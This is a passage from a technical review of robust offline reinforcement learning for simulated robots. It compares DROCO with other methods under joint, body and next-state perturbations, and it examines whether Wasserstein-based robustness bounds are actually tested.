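DROCO scored 12 points lower than OTDF before the changes but higher under all three, so its advantage isn't just a smaller percentage loss from a lower starting score. Percentages can mislead in other comparisons, because a lower bound on value limits the absolute loss. Under the morphology shift, for example, IGDF lost a larger share of its score than OTDF but fewer points, about 38 against 50.

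Qiao and colleagues repeated these tests on one pair for each of the other three robots, and report that DROCO was the most robust in each case. On the walker, the strongest next-state attack reduced DROCO's score from 106.0 to 81.2, a loss of 23.4%, while OTDF lost 55.9% and IGDF 75.3%. With half or all of the original target data, every method withstood the attack better, and DROCO still did best.

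These robustness tests cover four of the 32 pairs, all with expert data, and leave out BOSA, which had the best score on the unchanged halfcheetah. The results are good evidence that DROCO is more robust than IGDF and OTDF when expert data are available, but they don't show much about how it would compare with BOSA or perform with poorer data.

### Tested changes and the changes in the theorems

The next-state attack makes the kind of change that the state-perturbation operator is designed to withstand, so doing well against it shows that the training achieved its direct aim. However, the attack uses a learned value function to find the worst state, so errors in that function weaken the attack.

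Joint and body changes are a more independent test, because the simulator's physics determines the next state. The kinematic test is still close to the training data, since the halfcheetah source log comes from a robot with a restricted joint. Qiao and colleagues suggest that DROCO lost more under the morphology shift because its source data contained no such change. If so, its robustness depends on which changes the data include, whereas a bound for a given radius covers every kernel within that radius. It's also possible that the easy morphology shift moves next states farther than the easy kinematic one. The labels easy, medium and hard don't give distances, so they can't be used to check this.

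All three kinds of change act persistently in a deterministic simulator, so W1 and W∞ are equal. None of them causes rare long jumps, such as a motor cutting out at one step in a hundred. The claimed deployment guarantee fails for such jumps, so the tests couldn't have exposed that error.

The one Wasserstein distance in the experiments is the distance OTDF computes between the source and target logs, treating each combination of state, action and next state as a single point. This distance depends on which states and actions each log contains as well as on the dynamics. OTDF uses it only to choose training data, and it doesn't measure the change in dynamics at test time.

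### How much pessimism the training used

A DROCO update takes the lowest predicted value only if the penalty coefficient β is 1. Qiao and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, and found that values up to 1 suit most tasks. On medium-quality data with kinematic shifts, 0.1 worked best for the hopper and 1.0 for the walker. Their final settings for the 32 pairs are as follows:

| β | Number of pairs |
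|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 2 |

In 25 of the 32 pairs, training used only part of the penalty. The halfcheetah policy in the main robustness test had β = 0.1, so if the source's next state is worth 100 and the lowest prediction is 80, its update uses 98. The proposition uses the full worst case, which is 80 in this example. The learned value is therefore much less pessimistic than the proposition's, and the proposition wouldn't cover this policy even if its proof were correct.

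In an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a method at a time, fixing β at 1 for every task slightly lowered the scores in the unchanged target and slightly improved robustness, as one would expect from a more pessimistic value. Replacing the Huber loss with squared error made the policies less robust to all three kinds of change. This suggests that the measured robustness comes partly from the Huber loss, which isn't in the propositions, and not only from the pessimistic update.

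The number of predictive networks had little effect on scores in the unchanged target. Ensembles of three, five, seven and nine networks had average scores between 73.2 and 74.7 over eight datasets. A larger ensemble might still matter after a change in dynamics.

The best β and Huber threshold vary by task. For a new task, Qiao and colleagues suggest starting with β at or below 1 and a threshold of 30 or 50. They tune further by comparing scores, but this requires running each candidate policy in the target environment, which is impossible with only two fixed logs.

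### Earlier tests with changed masses and bodies

Kuang and colleagues tested the state-perturbation idea in 2021 by adding their gradient penalty to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for learning policies by trial and error. They trained policies on the hopper, the walker, halfcheetah and a double pendulum on a cart. A grid search on the hopper favoured ε = 0.005. Results hardly changed for ε between 0.001 and 0.005, but policies trained with 0.01 or more could perform poorly.

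Kuang and colleagues then varied the mass or friction of the simulated robots. Each point on their curves averages 160 episodes, from five seeds, four policies from late in training per seed and eight episodes per policy. The penalised policies were more robust to these changes than ordinary policies and scored almost the same in the training environment. They were also compared with policies trained by domain randomization, which varies a chosen physical parameter during training. Policies trained with varied mass were robust to changes in mass but did poorly when friction changed, and the reverse held for policies trained with varied friction. The penalised policies were robust to both changes, although neither parameter was varied during their training.

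In another test, they drew masses and frictions at random and recorded 100,000 returns per task. The hopper's mass ranged from 40% to 160% of its original value. The penalised policies earned high returns more consistently on three of the robots. On the double pendulum, the two methods did about equally well, because only extreme changes hurt either of them.

Kuang and colleagues set the spread of these parameters so that performance dropped markedly at the extremes. They therefore chose the size of the test changes by their effect on reward, which a bound is supposed to predict. They also choose ε in relation to reward, and recommend starting the search where the penalty is about 0.5% of the training objective. Neither choice is based on how far the robot's next state moves when its mass changes.

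The simulated cart with a 50 N motor gives a rough idea of the mismatch. If its mass drops from 10 kg to 4 kg, a full push adds 0.25 m/s per step instead of 0.1 m/s. If the standard deviation of its velocity is 1 m/s, the next state moves by 0.15 standard deviations, which is 30 times the ε of 0.005 used in training. The hopper's dynamics differ from the cart's, but the more extreme tests probably went well beyond the set of next states that the penalty represents. Good results in those tests are useful evidence about the method, but they don't follow from any theorem with ε = 0.005.

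Queeney and colleagues measured safety as well as reward. Their five tasks are swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy counts as safe if the robot breaks a limit, such as a maximum joint speed, on at most 100 of them. They trained with average perturbations of 2%. In testing, they varied the pole's length by up to 25%, the two-legged robot's torso length between a third and five thirds of its normal length, and the four-legged robot's torso density by up to 50%. They used five seeds and ran each policy ten times in each test environment.

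| Training method | Safe cases | Reward relative to standard | Cost relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed next states | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Domain randomization, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Perturbing next states gave almost the same safety as training against an adversary. Adversarial training incurred higher costs during training because the adversary actually disturbs the robot. Domain randomization earned the most reward when it varied the parameter that later changed, but helped little when it varied a different one. The safety gain also appeared with a second method of enforcing the cost limit, where the share of safe cases rose from 62% to 92%.

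Queeney and colleagues say they don't expect safety in every test environment, since training considers only a limited set of changes. Nobody measured which test environments belong to that set. Halving the density of a free body doubles the change in velocity that a given force produces per step, while the method allows a change of at most 4% in any coordinate of a step. The torso is only part of the robot, so halving its density has a smaller effect, but that effect may still exceed 4%. The results, with 87% of cases safe and 13% unsafe, therefore neither confirm nor refute the robustness guarantee.

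### Weakened motors and data coverage

Actuator faults resemble the worn joint more closely. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) tested faults that multiply each motor command by a factor fixed for a whole episode. The factors came either from random draws in a range around 1 or from a search of that range for the most harmful combination. The search used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, combines them and retains those that reduce the reward most. Because the reward penalizes large commands, the fault slightly changes the reward as well as the dynamics.

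The experiments tested three offline algorithms on the hopper, halfcheetah and ant, with 1,000 trials per condition. Policies trained offline were more vulnerable than policies trained by trial and error, and their robustness depended on how much of the state and action space the training data covered. This agrees with the hopper test, in which a smaller target log produced a more fragile policy. Policies trained by trial and error learn to recover because they stumble often, and a log of expert walking contains few stumbles.

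Ayabe and colleagues also trained on datasets with perturbed actions, but this alone brought no significant improvement. They perturbed the actions in an existing expert dataset, apparently leaving the recorded states unchanged. If so, the altered data still don't include what happens after a weakened joint puts the robot in an unfamiliar posture.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) gives a related reason for the fragility. Offline algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded actions, and some of those actions may work only on an undamaged robot. Data recorded without robot faults can't show which ones, so the paper trains the policy further in the environment.

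Wang and colleagues report that their relaxed kernel consistently outperformed earlier methods on offline benchmarks, with the clearest gains on Adroit and AntMaze. DROCO and its competitors failed on these tasks, but the results aren't directly comparable because those methods had to combine data from two different robots. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues also claim a lower bound on performance, but they don't mention measuring the distance between kernels or comparing the bound with the achieved return.

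### Measuring the distance and checking the bound

The studies that changed the robots describe the size of their changes in different units, none of which is a Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions:

| Study | Change at test time | Stated size | Setting used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | Mass, friction | Fraction of the normal value | ε = 0.005 |
| Queeney and colleagues | Pole length, torso length or density | Physical value | 2% average perturbation |
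| Ayabe and colleagues | Motor commands | Fraction of the command | No protection against faults |
| Qiao and colleagues | Joints, body parts | Easy, medium, hard | β from 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Worst next state | Scale from 0 to 0.2 | β from 0.1 to 1.2 |

The next-state attack comes closest, because its scale is related to the radius ε. But Qiao and colleagues don't say how the two are related, so the radius is unknown. Neither Kuang and colleagues nor Queeney and colleagues compare a predicted lower bound with the return that the policy achieved. Qiao and colleagues don't either, though they plot learned values beside normalised scores for two tasks. The learned values discount later rewards, but the scores come from undiscounted totals, so the two curves can't show whether the bound held.

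The same simulators could be used to test such a bound directly. The experimenter would first fix the units, the norm, the time step and γ, then train a policy and freeze it. Before changing the dynamics, they would compute a lower bound on the policy's value from several starting states for a range of radii. For DROCO, this would mean training with the full penalty and an actual search over U_ε(s').

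To measure a change, the experimenter would put the original and altered simulators in the same state, give both the same action and compare the next states. If both simulators are deterministic, the distance between those states is exactly W1. If they are random, the experimenter would feed both the same random numbers, and the average distance between the paired next states would be an upper bound on W1. Repeating this along the policy's path through the altered environment gives the average distance that the sharper Lipschitz bound uses.

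The uniform radius δ is harder to measure, because the sampled states may not include the one where the dynamics change most. The experimenter can avoid this by also testing artificial changes that move each next state by at most δ, so the radius is known in advance.

The experimenter would then run the policy in the altered environment from the same starting states and add up its discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.004 to the discounted return, so episodes of the usual length are long enough. If the discounted returns have a standard deviation of 10, their average over 400 episodes has a standard error of 0.5.

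Suppose the bound for some δ is 70, and the most harmful change found within δ leaves the policy with a value of 85. If the bound is valid, the robust value lies between 70 and 85. A better search for harmful changes could lower the 85, and a better calculation of the bound could raise the 70. If some change within δ instead left a value of 65, with a standard error of 0.5, either the theorem or the computation would have to be wrong.

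The test should include two changes with the same W1 and different W∞. One would move every next state by 0.01, and the other would move a randomly chosen 1% of next states by 1. A state-perturbation value with ε = 0.01 must hold for the first change but may fail for the second. Qiao and colleagues' deployment guarantee, as stated, covers both if its threshold c is at least 0.01.
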